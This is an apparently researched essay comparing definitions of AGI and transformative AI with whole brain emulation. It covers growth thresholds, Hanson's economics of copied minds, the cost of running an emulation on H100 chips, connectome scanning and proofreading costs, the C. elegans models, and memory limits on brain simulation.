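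*How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines* rejects the growth definition for a related reason. The date that matters for planning is the point of no return, when people lose the chance to change how things turn out. That could easily come several years before AI meets Cotra's definition, though it could also come several years after. In either case, someone trying to prevent a disaster would be planning around the wrong date if they used the growth definition. An investor or a finance minister might still care most about growth.

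### A transition with several causes

Historians don't agree that any single technology caused the industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone attribute such changes to clusters of technologies, probably interacting with other changes in society. They add that AI might be an exception, since it is more a method for producing many technologies than a single technology.

If world growth rose tenfold in the 2030s while robots became cheap and solar power became almost free, it would be hard to determine how much of the growth was due to AI. Estimating how much would be lost without each cause doesn't settle it, because the shares can add up to more than 100%. A modern farm, for example, would lose most of its harvest without tractors and all of it without farmers. Karnofsky deals with this by requiring AI, or a technology it developed, to be the "most significant driver", but historians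 would still have to decide which driver was the most significant.

Earlier AI also contributes to faster growth. Suppose each year's model is a little better than the last, and growth climbs steadily from 3% to 30% over fifteen years. No single model has caused a tenfold acceleration, because each arrives in a world that its predecessors have already sped up. Cotra, speaking in 2021, suggested imagining the model dropped into the world as it was that day and asking whether the economy would double within a couple of years. This gives every model the same starting point, but it is a thought experiment that can't be run in practice.

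Statistics on growth can't identify the cause either. The essay on Roodman's model extrapolates gross world product from its history and dates transformative AI to the first point where output doubles fast enough. The extrapolation uses no information about AI. The essay acknowledges this weakness and advises against using the result as a prediction.

### Whether the term is too vague to score

A sceptic could argue that a "transition comparable to the industrial revolution" has already happened. By one set of estimates, the world economy nearly tripled between 1760 and 1840, the period often given for the industrial revolution, and grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020. Computers were essential to much of that later growth, so ordinary software arguably became transformative long ago. The definition contains no clear reason to exclude it, and there is no agreed way to tell whether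 a forecast of the year transformative AI will arrive has come true.

The best answer to the sceptic is that the industrial revolution mattered because it changed the rate of growth. On the sceptic's own figures, average growth rose from about 1.4% a year in the earlier period to 4.3% in the later one, a threefold rise rather than a tenfold one. Computers can't explain most of that rise, because the economy had already more than tripled between 1940 and 1965, when few businesses owned one. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that electricity, television and computers all spread through the leading economies without growth visibly rising above the usual 2%.

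This answer makes the comparison work only by adding a number to it. Without that number, applying Karnofsky's definitions is a matter of judgement, as he admits. He called even the longer version "far from precise" and hoped it would help people decide for themselves whether transformative AI had arrived. That is good enough for a foundation choosing what to fund, but two careful people could still disagree. His 2021 forecast has the same problem, since it was for something "PASTA-like enough" to qualify as transformative AI.

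Cotra told Filan that the definition lacked concreteness, but defended it because it captured what her colleagues cared about, and said they used more specific scenarios when planning. Convergence Analysis' *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk* calls the term both widely used and well defined. It is widely used, but it can mean the equivalent of electricity, an industrial revolution or a few years of 7% growth, so it is not well defined until a writer chooses one of these meanings.

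A forecast that anyone could score might read: "Gross world product, adjusted for inflation and as published by the World Bank, will at least double over some four-year period ending before 2045." This doesn't mention AI, so it could come true for another reason. It would also miss a permanent dictatorship or software that governments had banned. Adding "because of AI" would bring back the argument about causes, though most people would probably agree on the main cause of such a large and sudden change.

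A definition based on a growth rate is at least hard to weaken. Cotra described a panel in New York whose moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do. Seven or eight of the roughly ten panellists thought AGI would more likely than not exist by 2030. Eight also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When Cotra asked how both could be true, some of them switched to a weaker definition of AGI and said it more or less existed already.

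## Whether reaching one threshold means reaching the others

The New York panellists who expected both AGI and more jobs contradicted themselves only if a machine that can do everything people do must also transform the economy. Karnofsky thinks such a machine very likely would, and the economist Robin Hanson has long argued that brain emulations would too. Both arguments depend on assumptions about the machine's cost and speed.

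### From a human emulation to AGI

A species-generic emulation of a human would have the full human range of behaviour and learning, so it would qualify as Legg's "minimal AGI", which only has to match what people can typically do. Its makers wouldn't need a theory of intelligence. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) compares emulation to porting a program to a new computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program if they understand its language. For a brain, the "language" is the behaviour of small units such as cells and synapses.

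Less complete emulations don't count as AGI. For example, an emulation of a human brain whose synapses couldn't change would score zero for storing new memories, so it would fail Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. It also couldn't learn new skills, which Morris and colleagues require.

An emulation could also fall short of some definitions of AGI because it runs too slowly. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson said that running an emulation twice as fast would take hardware costing twice as much, so very cheap ones might run at a thousandth of human speed. At that rate, an hour's thought takes 42 days. The emulation could still be perfectly faithful, and it might pass as minimal AGI if the test had no time limit. But it couldn't be a one-hour AGI in Ngo's sense, because it would have to beat experts who have only an hour. It would also lose marks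 for speed under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition.

Even at full speed, a copy of one ordinary person falls short of Competent AGI, as every human does. If the original person was talented enough, the emulation's owners could train one copy for each trade, and the team might meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, though not a definition that requires a single system. A very fast emulation could instead learn the trades one after another, but a hundred trades at five years each would take 500 years of experience. Hanson expects minds to become fragile after perhaps several centuries.

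### Whether an emulation is AI at all

In 1994, Hanson used "A.I." for the problem of designing intelligent systems from scratch, so he did not count emulations as AI. His scenario assumes that this problem stays unsolved while brain scanning succeeds. Under his definition, an emulation could never be AGI or transformative AI, however capable, because both are kinds of AI.

He later changed his usage. According to the summary of his book *The Age of Em*, he expects the next era to arise from "artificial intelligence in the form of brain emulations". The later usage fits better with definitions of AGI that ignore how a system works inside, but the earlier one isn't unreasonable, since engineers who copy a mind haven't designed one. Anyone forecasting AGI by 2060 should choose between the two in advance, because if the first human-level software is an emulation, whether the forecast is correct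 will depend on which usage applies.

### Hanson's lawyer and Karnofsky's duplicator

Hanson's argument that emulations would transform the economy depends on copying. He imagines an emulated contract lawyer deciding whether to let someone copy her. The copy could start work at once, without a childhood or law school. If its wages would cover a life worth living and repay a loan for its hardware, she might well agree. Even if most emulated lawyers refused, the few who accepted could keep making copies until the wage for contract law fell to the lowest that any of them would take. There would be more contract lawyers than ever, but many human lawyers would lose their jobs.

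In the interview with io9, Hanson says the resulting wage would be the cost of renting the hardware, plus the cost of training one emulation divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two good emulations to compete for the job. With a billion copies of one excellent lawyer, the training cost per copy almost disappears, leaving mainly the cost of the hardware. Hanson reaches the same conclusion in his book, in a passage that appears on Econlib. He thinks an economy of emulations could double every month, which would far exceed Cotra's threshold for transformative AI.

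Karnofsky reaches a similar conclusion in *The Most Important Century*, a series on his blog Cold Takes, by asking what would happen if a machine could copy people instantly. He thinks a loop drove growth for most of history, in which people had ideas, the ideas raised output, and the extra output fed more people, who had more ideas. The loop broke when richer people began having fewer children. Copying would restore it, because extra output could pay for extra workers directly, and Karnofsky thinks the economy could then double every year or even every month.

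Nobody can copy people that way, but software could have the same effect. Karnofsky uses the term "digital people" for detailed computer simulations of people that react to events as the people themselves would. Brain emulations are his main example, though he also allows for digital people not copied from a brain. According to Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, a simple virtual office with a screen and keyboard would let them do most remote work. They would then closely resemble the virtual worker that Cotra considered sufficient for transformative AI. Karnofsky expects them to have nearly the same effect on productivity even if they aren't conscious.

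### The price of an emulated hour

In Hanson's formula, wages fall to the cost of the hardware that runs an emulation. If that hardware costs more than a human worker, nobody hires the emulation and wages don't fall.

Suppose that running one human emulation at normal speed takes 20,000 H100s, the top-end Nvidia chips of 2023. This is a rough figure that depends mainly on how much memory it takes to hold the state of every synapse. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives the price in its title for completed rentals in mid-October, and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. At the lower price, the emulation costs:

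20,000 × $2.74 = $54,800 an hour

A well-paid professional might cost an employer $200 an hour. The table shows how far the comparison moves under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Cost per hour of work | Multiple of $200 |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 chips at $2.74 | $54,800 | 274 |
| Advertised price of $3.53 | $70,600 | 353 |
| Half as many chips | $27,400 | 137 |
| Twice as many chips | $109,600 | 548 |
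| The same chips run it at five times human speed | $10,960 | 55 |
| It works 8 hours and rests for 16 with the chips still running | $164,400 | 822 |

Hanson suggests avoiding the cost of rest by making a fresh copy each morning and ending it after eight hours' work. Even then, a working year of 2,000 hours would cost about $110 million, compared with $400,000 for the professional. Running the emulation more slowly wouldn't make the work cheaper. At a thousandth of the speed, it might cost only $55 an hour, but each hour of work would take a thousand hours. The cost would probably be higher, because a slow emulation still needs storage for all its synapses.

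Karnofsky's condition about jobs requires AI to work for about what people cost, and this emulation costs hundreds of times too much to meet it. His condition about science has no cost limit. A government could in principle spend $110 billion a year on a thousand emulated scientists, who might invent something that changed the world. But at human speed they would do no more research than a thousand human scientists of the same ability. The government could hire those people for less than 1% of the price, so the emulations would make sense only if they were copies of someone irreplaceable.

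Genewein and colleagues report that the amount of computing a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. If that continued and nothing else changed, the emulation would match the cost of the $200-an-hour professional in about 14 years and that of a $20-an-hour worker in about 20. Doubling the number of chips the emulation needs would add less than two years, so the estimate is not very sensitive to the chip count.

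Rental prices haven't followed that trend recently. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, because AI companies wanted more chips than they could get. Anyone running emulations would have to compete with AI companies for the same hardware. A million emulated workers, about the workforce of one large city, would need 20 billion H100s.

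The calculation also depends on how much biological detail the model includes. The Cold Takes FAQ uses a much lower estimate of the computing power needed to match a brain's inputs and outputs. In 2021, a $10,000 computer supplied about a tenth of the computing power in the best guess, so the full amount would have cost about $100,000. Spread over five working years, that is $10 an hour before electricity. The high-end estimate was ten million times the best guess, and that much computing power would have cost about $1 trillion.

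The $10 figure doesn't support the argument about emulations, because software that only matches a brain's inputs and outputs is a simulation, not an emulation. Such software might still be a digital person in Karnofsky's sense, so his economic argument is stronger for digital people in general than for emulations. But he expects even digital people to be very expensive until a productivity explosion makes them cheap. Workers that expensive could hardly start the explosion themselves, but Karnofsky thinks advanced AI might speed up science first. In that case, emulations would arrive in an economy that AI was already transforming.

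### From AGI to transformative AI

Karnofsky argues that a system able to do every intellectual task a person can would probably meet his condition about jobs. He adds that such a system would probably be far better than people at some things, and so would likely meet his other conditions too. The copying argument also applies, because extra output buys more chips, which run more AGI workers that find more ways to raise output.

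An AGI that was expensive at first would probably become affordable much sooner than an emulation. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, because both software and hardware improve. If an AGI and an emulation both cost $54,800 an hour at first, the AGI would cost about $214 an hour after four years at that rate, whereas hardware improvements alone would take 14 years to bring the emulation that low. Engineers can replace a language model with any smaller one that does the same work, but any shortcut in an emulation has to preserve the brain's own workings.

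Cheap AGI need not mean fast growth, however. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* points out that it may be much easier to add AGIs than factories and machines. The resulting shortage of physical equipment would hold back output, and human wages could fall unless new technology made workers productive enough to compensate. A country's wages could therefore collapse, which most people would call transformative, without its growth coming near Cotra's tenfold acceleration.

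Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in doubting that AGI must transform the economy. Genewein and colleagues summarise their view as the possibility that AGI is a "normal technology", whose effects would be profound but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and would arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt. On this view, even if the machines could do the work, firms and governments would not adopt them quickly.

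Both sides could be right, because they may be using different definitions. Karnofsky's condition about jobs concerns only ability and cost, so an AGI could meet it even if offices took fifty years to adopt the software. The step from AGI to transformative AI is then true almost by definition, and we learn nothing about the economy from it. Under his short definition, AGI counts as transformative only if the transition actually happens. Cotra's definition leaves the most room for real disagreement, because growth might not rise tenfold even if people used the software wherever it was profitable.

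If AGI is defined weakly enough, reaching it does not mean reaching transformative AI. Emerging AGI existed by 2023, and the world economy is still growing at roughly 3% a year.

### Transformative AI that is not AGI

Karnofsky wanted the term "transformative AI" to cover systems that beat people in only a few areas. One of his examples is AI that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up technology as much as the industrial revolution did. Another is AI that speeds up only one or two very important sciences. AISafety.info says that PASTA, which automates research, is enough for explosive effects even if it isn't AGI.

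A fair objection is that research takes almost every ability. Scientists have to learn new methods, notice when an instrument is faulty and persuade colleagues to change course. An AI that did all of this in every field would have few intellectual gaps, and would probably meet a definition that requires the ability to do most cognitive tasks. It could still fall short of the 100% score that Hendrycks and colleagues require, perhaps because of poor hearing. An AI that did research in only one science is a better counterexample, because it could transform medicine or energy while being unable to do most other jobs.

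Recent work shows that an AI system's research ability can far exceed its other abilities. Genewein and colleagues list AI runs that generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch and translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. These results don't amount to a new industrial revolution, and nobody has shown that the same systems can pass the coffee test.

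Surveillance needs even less versatility. A government could already record most calls and street-camera footage, but it would need an enormous staff to listen and watch. AI that did only this work could let a small group find every opponent and stay in power indefinitely. The AI wouldn't have to learn a trade, plan a project or write a contract. Karnofsky says that whether this counted as transformative would depend on how events played out.

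Whether a change counts as transformative can also depend on its speed. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024), from Stanford University, attributes to Karnofsky a definition in which the transition takes "a much shorter time period" than the earlier revolutions did, but his 2016 wording has no such condition. A surveillance state that took two centuries to spread across the world could be transformative under the 2016 wording but would not be under the white paper's version.

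Karnofsky's condition about jobs comes closest to making transformative AI imply AGI. Software that can do most of the world's paid work nearly meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, although the charter requires it to outperform people and Karnofsky doesn't. But he writes of "systems", so thousands of specialised programs could together meet his condition without any one of them being general.

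AGI or transformative AI could exist without a whole brain emulation, though either might help scientists build one. Genewein and colleagues warn that even AI far beyond human level might fail to build one.

| Claim | Wording under which it holds | Wording under which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A human emulation is AGI | AGI does what people typically can, and the emulation learns and runs at human speed | The emulation can't learn or is very slow, or AGI must match skilled adults in most trades |
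| A human emulation is transformative AI | Karnofsky's jobs condition, once an emulation costs about as much as a worker | The same condition at $54,800 an hour |
| AGI is transformative AI | Karnofsky's jobs condition, if the AGI does half of paid work at human cost | His short definition, while the AGI is too expensive, banned or slow to spread |
| Transformative AI is AGI | Roughly, the jobs condition combined with OpenAI's charter | The science condition for AI that excels in one field, or the surveillance condition |
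| AGI or transformative AI is a brain emulation | None | All |

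## How hard it is to emulate a human brain

The largest complete wiring map of any brain is of a male fruit fly's. It covers over 166,000 neurons and came out of a decade-long partnership, according to Google Research. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 500,000 times as many. But size can't be the only difficulty, because researchers mapped the wiring of a worm's 302 neurons in 1986 and still can't emulate the worm.

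### The argument that it can be done

Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2008 that engineers could probably emulate a brain by extending existing technology. If their five main premises are true, emulation requires only a detailed enough scan, accurate rules for how each part behaves, and a big enough computer.

The first premise, computability, is that a computer can calculate everything in the brain that affects behaviour. Some theorists suspect that minds depend on quantum effects that ordinary brain models leave out. Sandberg and Bostrom reply that a simulation of every particle would plausibly capture even those effects, though it might never be practical. Simple arithmetic has worked well so far in small cases. Zanichelli and colleagues report that Shiu's model of the fly brain matched 91% of 164 experimental results, but this is weak support for the premise because the results were mostly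 about feeding and grooming.

Sandberg and Bostrom also assume "non-organicism", meaning that engineers can copy a brain without understanding how it thinks, as long as they know its parts and how those parts interact. But without some understanding of how the brain thinks, it is hard to know what to measure or how to repair a model that goes wrong. They accept that emulation needs some of this understanding.

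In 2024, Lappalainen and colleagues modelled the fly's visual system from its wiring. They didn't know the strengths of the synapses, so they trained the model to detect motion, and its cells came to respond much as real ones do. This worked because they already knew what the circuit was for. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* that a different task might have required different synapse strengths. Nobody could name a single task on which to train a model of a whole human brain.

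Emulation depends most on the premise of scale separation, which holds that below some level of detail, small events don't matter individually. Physicists can predict a laser's beam without following each atom, but they can't predict turbulence without following the small eddies. If the brain is like turbulence at every level, emulation is infeasible.

Stimulating a single neuron can change an animal's decision, so a model must include single neurons, but this doesn't show that it must include molecules. A more serious problem is that signals in the worm often take different routes from those its wiring predicts, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. Researchers found this by activating neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measuring how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs. A model of the worm therefore needs more than neurons and synapses, though adding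 the concentrations of those chemicals might be enough.

Component tractability is the assumption that scientists can understand the brain's parts well enough to model them accurately. The main obstacle, according to Kording and colleagues, is that many different combinations of synapse strengths and cell properties produce the same activity, so a model can match a recording even when its synapse strengths and cell properties are wrong. Progress since 2008 has been mixed. For some classes of synapse, size and cell type predict much of the effect on the next neuron, but synapses that look alike can behave differently.

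The last premise, simulation tractability, is that a practical computer could run the resulting model. Later progress has supported this premise more than the others, since a single graphics chip can now simulate a nervous system the size of an insect's.

### How to map a brain

Nearly all existing maps of synapses come from electron microscopy. Technicians preserve the dead animal's brain with chemicals and stain it with heavy metals so that the cells stand out. They cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, about a thousandth of the width of a human hair, and photograph each slice with a beam of electrons. Software then lines up the pictures and traces every neuron from slice to slice. People check for places where the software has lost track of a thin fibre or wrongly joined two cells.

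Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). At the same number of images per cubic millimetre, a human brain would need about 600 trillion.

Checking the software's work used to take even longer than imaging the brain. In 2018, reconstructing a fly neuron took over 11 hours of human work on average. A later project, FlyWire, cut proofreading to 19 minutes per neuron. At that rate, proofreading a human brain would still take nearly 14 million people working full-time for a year. Zanichelli and colleagues say that newer software has reduced the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging, at least for a cubic millimetre of mammal brain.

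Electron microscopy also shows very little about the molecules in cells, although it shows the cells' shapes. Expansion microscopy shows both. Technicians fill the preserved tissue with a gel, loosen the tissue chemically and add water. The gel swells and pulls the molecules apart while keeping them in roughly the same arrangement. Fluorescent antibodies then stick to chosen proteins and make them glow, and an ordinary light microscope can pick out details that would otherwise be too small. A human brain expanded 16-fold in each direction would fill about five cubic metres.

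Expanding the tissue can also make neurons easier to trace. The research organisation E11 Bio used viruses to give mouse neurons different combinations of 18 proteins, so that each cell carried a kind of barcode. Software could then match pieces of the same neuron across gaps, and it traced cells eight times as accurately as with a single colour. To use the method on a human brain, doctors would presumably have to give the viruses to a living person.

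The first worm map cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent zebrafish maps cost about $100 per neuron. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. To cut that to $1 billion, the price would have to fall to about one cent per neuron, even though human neurons are larger and more complicated than a zebrafish's.

Microscope speeds give another estimate of how long it would take to image a human brain. A team using a method called LICONN expanded mouse tissue 16-fold and imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope would need about 890,000 years for a human brain. A faster design, ExA-SPIM, collects data 56 times as quickly, which would reduce the total to about 16,000 microscope-years. However, ExA-SPIM has so far worked only at much lower resolution, and nobody has combined it with LICONN.

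| Basis of the estimate | Cost of one human brain | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Zebrafish price per neuron | $8.6 trillion | Human neurons cost no more than fish neurons |
| Fast electron microscopes at $575 an hour | About $7 trillion | The whole brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres |
| Fast expansion microscopes at $125 an hour | About $15 billion | The fast design reaches the same resolution |
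| Buying 16,000 fast expansion microscopes | $2.8–4 billion | A one-year scan, not counting staff, chemicals or storage |

The two hourly estimates use speeds and prices that Kording and colleagues collected, which they consider reliable only to within about a factor of ten. The lower totals depend on a machine that doesn't exist yet. They also cover only one round of staining, but a model that needs dozens of proteins would require several rounds.

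The largest human sample so far is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, some 0.00007% of the brain. (One table by Zanichelli and colleagues gives 0.000001%, but that doesn't fit the brain's volume.) Researchers had fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. The largest densely reconstructed mouse sample is also a cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain, but people are still proofreading a small fraction of its neurons. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres. One plans to use two microscopes, each with 91 electron beams, for five years. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain in the same time would take 40 to 50 such machines, though scaling up that project's plan by volume suggests nearly 90.

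The images would also be hard to store. Imaging a mouse brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would produce about a million terabytes of data, and a human brain would produce 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes. The best compression shrinks electron microscope images up to 128-fold, which would still leave at least 16 million terabytes for a human brain.

### From wiring to activity

A wiring map doesn't show the strengths of the synapses or the electrical properties of the cells, so researchers estimate them by recording living neurons. To record many neurons at once, they usually use calcium imaging, in which a microscope films neurons genetically altered to glow when active. The glow changes slowly, so the method often misses individual spikes.

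As of the 2025 report, nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while telling individual cells apart. The closest results covered about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of a worm's neurons. In mice, the record was about a million neurons, or 1% of the brain, filmed at two frames per second. In September 2026, Google Research announced a preliminary dataset called Fish Fire&Wire, which combines whole-brain activity with the wiring of the same larval zebrafish. The announcement doesn't include the share of neurons recorded, so the 90% mark may still stand.

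Recording a whole mouse brain this way looks physically impossible for now, because brain tissue scatters light and microscopes can see individual cells only 1 to 1.5 millimetres deep. In people, doctors can record single neurons only during medical treatment, and only in tiny regions. Anyone emulating a mammal will therefore have to work out from the scan what most of its neurons do.

Kording and colleagues propose training software to use images of brain tissue to predict how its synapses and cells respond to stimulation. Researchers would stimulate a small piece of living tissue, measure the responses, then preserve and image the same piece. With enough examples, the software might learn to predict the responses from the images alone. The recordings would need to cover enough kinds of parts, but not a whole brain. The precedent for the proposal is AlphaFold, which learned from a large,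 standardised collection of examples to predict the shapes of proteins.

No such collection exists for synapses. Kording and colleagues suggest starting with the retina, where the input is light and the output is well studied, and say that if the method fails there, the programme fails. They say it might also fail elsewhere, because some of the relevant molecules may change after death, a model trained on one species may not work for another, and nobody knows how small errors in trillions of synapses would add up.

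### Why a dead brain doesn't show how it learns

Someone who has never heard of chess could see from a photograph of a game where every piece stands, but not how a knight moves. A series of photographs of the same game would soon give them most of the rules. A brain scan for emulation is like the single photograph. It shows how the brain is arranged at one moment but not the rules by which it works, and it destroys the brain, so it can't be repeated.

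A synapse can change for a few seconds after a burst of activity, or for hours. Over days, whole synapses grow and disappear. Whether a synapse is about to get stronger depends on its recent history, on chemicals such as dopamine, and on the state of its proteins. Kording and colleagues say it is unknown how much of this a scan could reveal.

Methods that leave the brain alive don't solve the problem, because none of them can follow synapses throughout a brain. Microscopes can track some synapses near the surface of a living mouse's brain, but not the deeper ones. The MRI scanner that the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute is using covers much more of the brain and could in principle measure the same person again after a week of learning. But each point in its images contains thousands of neurons. Researchers can follow individual synapses more closely in tissue kept alive in a dish, but that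 tissue doesn't undergo sleep or stressful experiences, which both affect memory.

Most brain models therefore keep their long-term synapse strengths fixed. This makes little difference when simulating a brief behavior, such as a fly grooming its antennae, but the model becomes less accurate over longer periods as the real brain changes. Adding a learning rule wouldn't necessarily help, because even a slightly wrong rule would keep altering the synapses and its errors would build up.

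The errors might also be hard to spot. People who take benzodiazepine sedatives can sometimes hold a conversation and remember almost none of it the next day, so a chemical change can disrupt learning without disrupting speech. An emulation with the wrong rules could likewise do well in an hour-long interview but become a noticeably different person over a year.

A static map can still help explain learning when researchers combine it with other evidence. In 2026, a team led by Columbia University used this approach to model learning in part of the hindbrain of the elephantnose fish. Google Research, which helped with the map, calls the model the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. But it covers only one circuit, and a human emulation would need rules for how each kind of synapse changes during learning.

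Nobody knows how many experiments that would take. Kording and colleagues expect that even their more general method would need measurements from hundreds of classes of synapse, in different states and under several kinds of stimulation. If each measurement cost $50, a million would cost $50 million, far less than a human scan. A hundred million would cost $5 billion, more than the lowest estimate for the scan.

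### The worm, forty years after its map

The worm *C. elegans* is the best test of whether a wiring map is enough to emulate a brain, because neither scanning nor computing power is a serious obstacle. Researchers have made about ten maps of its wiring, and a home computer can run a model of its nervous system.

The original 1986 map took 15 years. The team's computer, with 64 kilobytes of memory, wasn't powerful enough, so they traced neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens. They also combined images from five worms, including a larva and a male. Later maps showed that 40–50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, so the combined map doesn't match any individual worm.

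The properties of the worm's cells are much less well known than its wiring. OpenWorm, a volunteer project launched in 2011, had electrical recordings for only a few of the worm's ion channels, the pores that let current through a cell's membrane. It had to estimate the rest from other species.

The most complete model, BAAIWorm (2024), simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in great detail and controls a virtual body that wriggles towards food. But its makers checked only five of those neurons against electrical recordings of real ones, and adjusted the connections until the activity of the whole network looked realistic. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes it as a model of one kind of behaviour, not a complete digital twin of the worm's nervous system.

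Zanichelli and colleagues add that no simulation of the worm includes neuropeptides, small proteins that neurons release to influence other cells, sometimes at a distance. Biologists have identified 461 pairings of neuropeptides with the receptors they act on. These molecules could partly explain why the worm's signals don't match its wiring.

Zanichelli and colleagues blame immature tools and scattered effort for the failure to emulate the worm's 302 neurons, so they don't think it makes emulating the human brain's 86 billion hopeless. Nobody could switch individual worm neurons on with light before 2005, and recording many neurons in a moving worm is still difficult. In 2023 a group proposed stimulating every neuron in turn and measuring how the others respond. This would take thousands of hours of experiments, and no organisation exists to run such a project.

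The worm is also a poor guide to mammals because few of its neurons fire the all-or-nothing spikes that most human neurons do, and because it depends heavily on signals outside synapses. So although forty years without a worm emulation is strong evidence that a wiring map isn't enough, it is weak evidence that thorough measurements would also be insufficient.

### Why memory limits more than speed

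Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power for several levels of detail. At level 5, which tracks electrical currents inside each cell, the model divides every neuron into about 10,000 small compartments:

10^15 compartments × 10^3 operations × 10^4 steps a second = 10^22 FLOP/s

Each second, an H100 chip can do about 67 trillion of the operations that brain models need, so level 5 would take around 150 million chips. For level 4, which treats each neuron as a single point, the roadmap gives a total of 10^18 FLOP/s, but the factors it lists multiply to 10^19, which raises the requirement from about 15,000 chips to 150,000.

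Zanichelli and colleagues use two reference models, one with point neurons and one with five compartments per neuron. For a human brain, the five-compartment model works out as follows:

- 86 billion neurons × 3.45 million FLOP/s = 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s
- 170 trillion synapses × 80,000 FLOP/s = 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

This is about 700 times less than level 5, mainly because it has so many fewer compartments. Synapses account for 98% of the work. (The same report's much lower figure for a mouse, around 100 trillion FLOP/s, seems to cover the neurons but not the synapses.)

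About 210,000 H100s could do that much arithmetic, but they couldn't read the data from memory fast enough. If each synapse takes 16 bytes and the model updates it 10,000 times a second, the chips have to read 27 million terabytes a second. An H100 can read about three terabytes a second, so the model would need about nine million of them.

Programmers can avoid most of this traffic, because a typical neuron fires only about once a second and nearly all the updates occur when nothing has happened. Between spikes, a synapse's state fades along a predictable curve, so the program can leave the synapse alone until the next spike arrives, then calculate how far the state has faded. The synapses then need hardly any arithmetic, and about 5,000 chips could do the whole calculation.

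The program still has to store every synapse, including the ones it isn't using. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so it would take 12,500 of them to hold a petabyte.

| What the chips have to store | Memory | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| The five-compartment model, at 16 bytes per synapse | 2.7 petabytes | 34,000 |
| The same with long-term plasticity, at 32 bytes | 5.4 petabytes | 68,000 |
| With plasticity, using less precise numbers | 3.6 petabytes | 45,000 |
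| The same, without many of the weakest synapses | 2 petabytes | 25,000 |
| The same, without most of the weaker synapses | 1 petabyte | 12,500 |

The last three rows give a range of very roughly 10,000 to 40,000 chips. The price of $54,800 an hour assumes 20,000, which is near the middle. The lower figures are the most doubtful, because nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works after losing its weaker synapses, and some of those synapses might store memories. Newer chips reduce the number in every row. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes of memory, so about 12,500 of these chips could hold the 3.6-petabyte version.

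Zanichelli and colleagues also conclude that memory and the connections between chips now limit simulations of mammal brains more than processing speed does. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) lists memory, delays, energy use and incomplete biological data as the central barriers to large simulations. The connections between chips matter because thousands of chips have to exchange spikes in sync every tenth of a millisecond. The 2024 Fudan simulation of 86 billion simple neurons used about 14,000 chips and took up to two minutes to simulate one second of activity.

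Building a working emulation would also take many trial runs, because researchers have to repeatedly adjust a model, run it and compare it with a real brain. According to *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, the size of detailed models and the computing power they need make them much harder to fit to an individual.

More computing power can't make up for missing measurements either. The Blue Brain Project used a supercomputer to model 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex with 14.2 billion synapses. No detailed map of the connections existed, so the software connected neurons wherever their branches came close enough, then removed connections until their numbers matched those in real tissue. The model's wiring was therefore realistic only on average.

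### People and money

Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that the field has more than 5,000 people, even counting everyone who works in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) started a five-year, $150 million programme of 11 projects to develop tools for mapping connections across whole brains. The lowest cost estimate for a human scan is nearly 20 times the programme's budget. One of the largest projects, a $33 million effort to map ten cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus, seems to have been set back when NIH priorities changed in early 2025, though the work is apparently continuing without NIH support.

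Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting thorough measurements from worms, zebrafish and flies first, to find out which biological details an emulation needs. They estimate that a comprehensive mouse programme would cost between $100 million and billions of dollars, and think that success in mice would probably trigger massive investment in human emulation. Skipping the animals would be risky even for a very rich funder. If a human emulation failed because it needed data on a protein that nobody had stained for, there might be no intact tissue left to test.

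## Why AGI is judged easier than emulating a brain

People who think AGI is easier than emulating a brain mostly argue that its developers can build it any way they like, as long as it can do what people do. They don't have to preserve a brain, slice it or find out how its synapses change.

### Freedom to use any design

The argument has three premises:

1. Human brains are physical objects with general intelligence, so general intelligence is physically possible.
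2. A machine that matches what brains do is AGI, whatever its design.
3. Engineers can find a working design by training, without understanding it.

If all three are true, AGI can be achieved in more ways than emulation, which has to reproduce one particular design. The usual comparison is with aircraft. Birds showed that something heavier than air could fly, but engineers built aircraft with fixed wings and propellers long before anyone could have copied a bird in detail.

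Part of the argument is simple logic. If a working emulation of a human counts as AGI, then AGI must be at least as likely by any given date:

P(AGI) ≥ P(human emulation)

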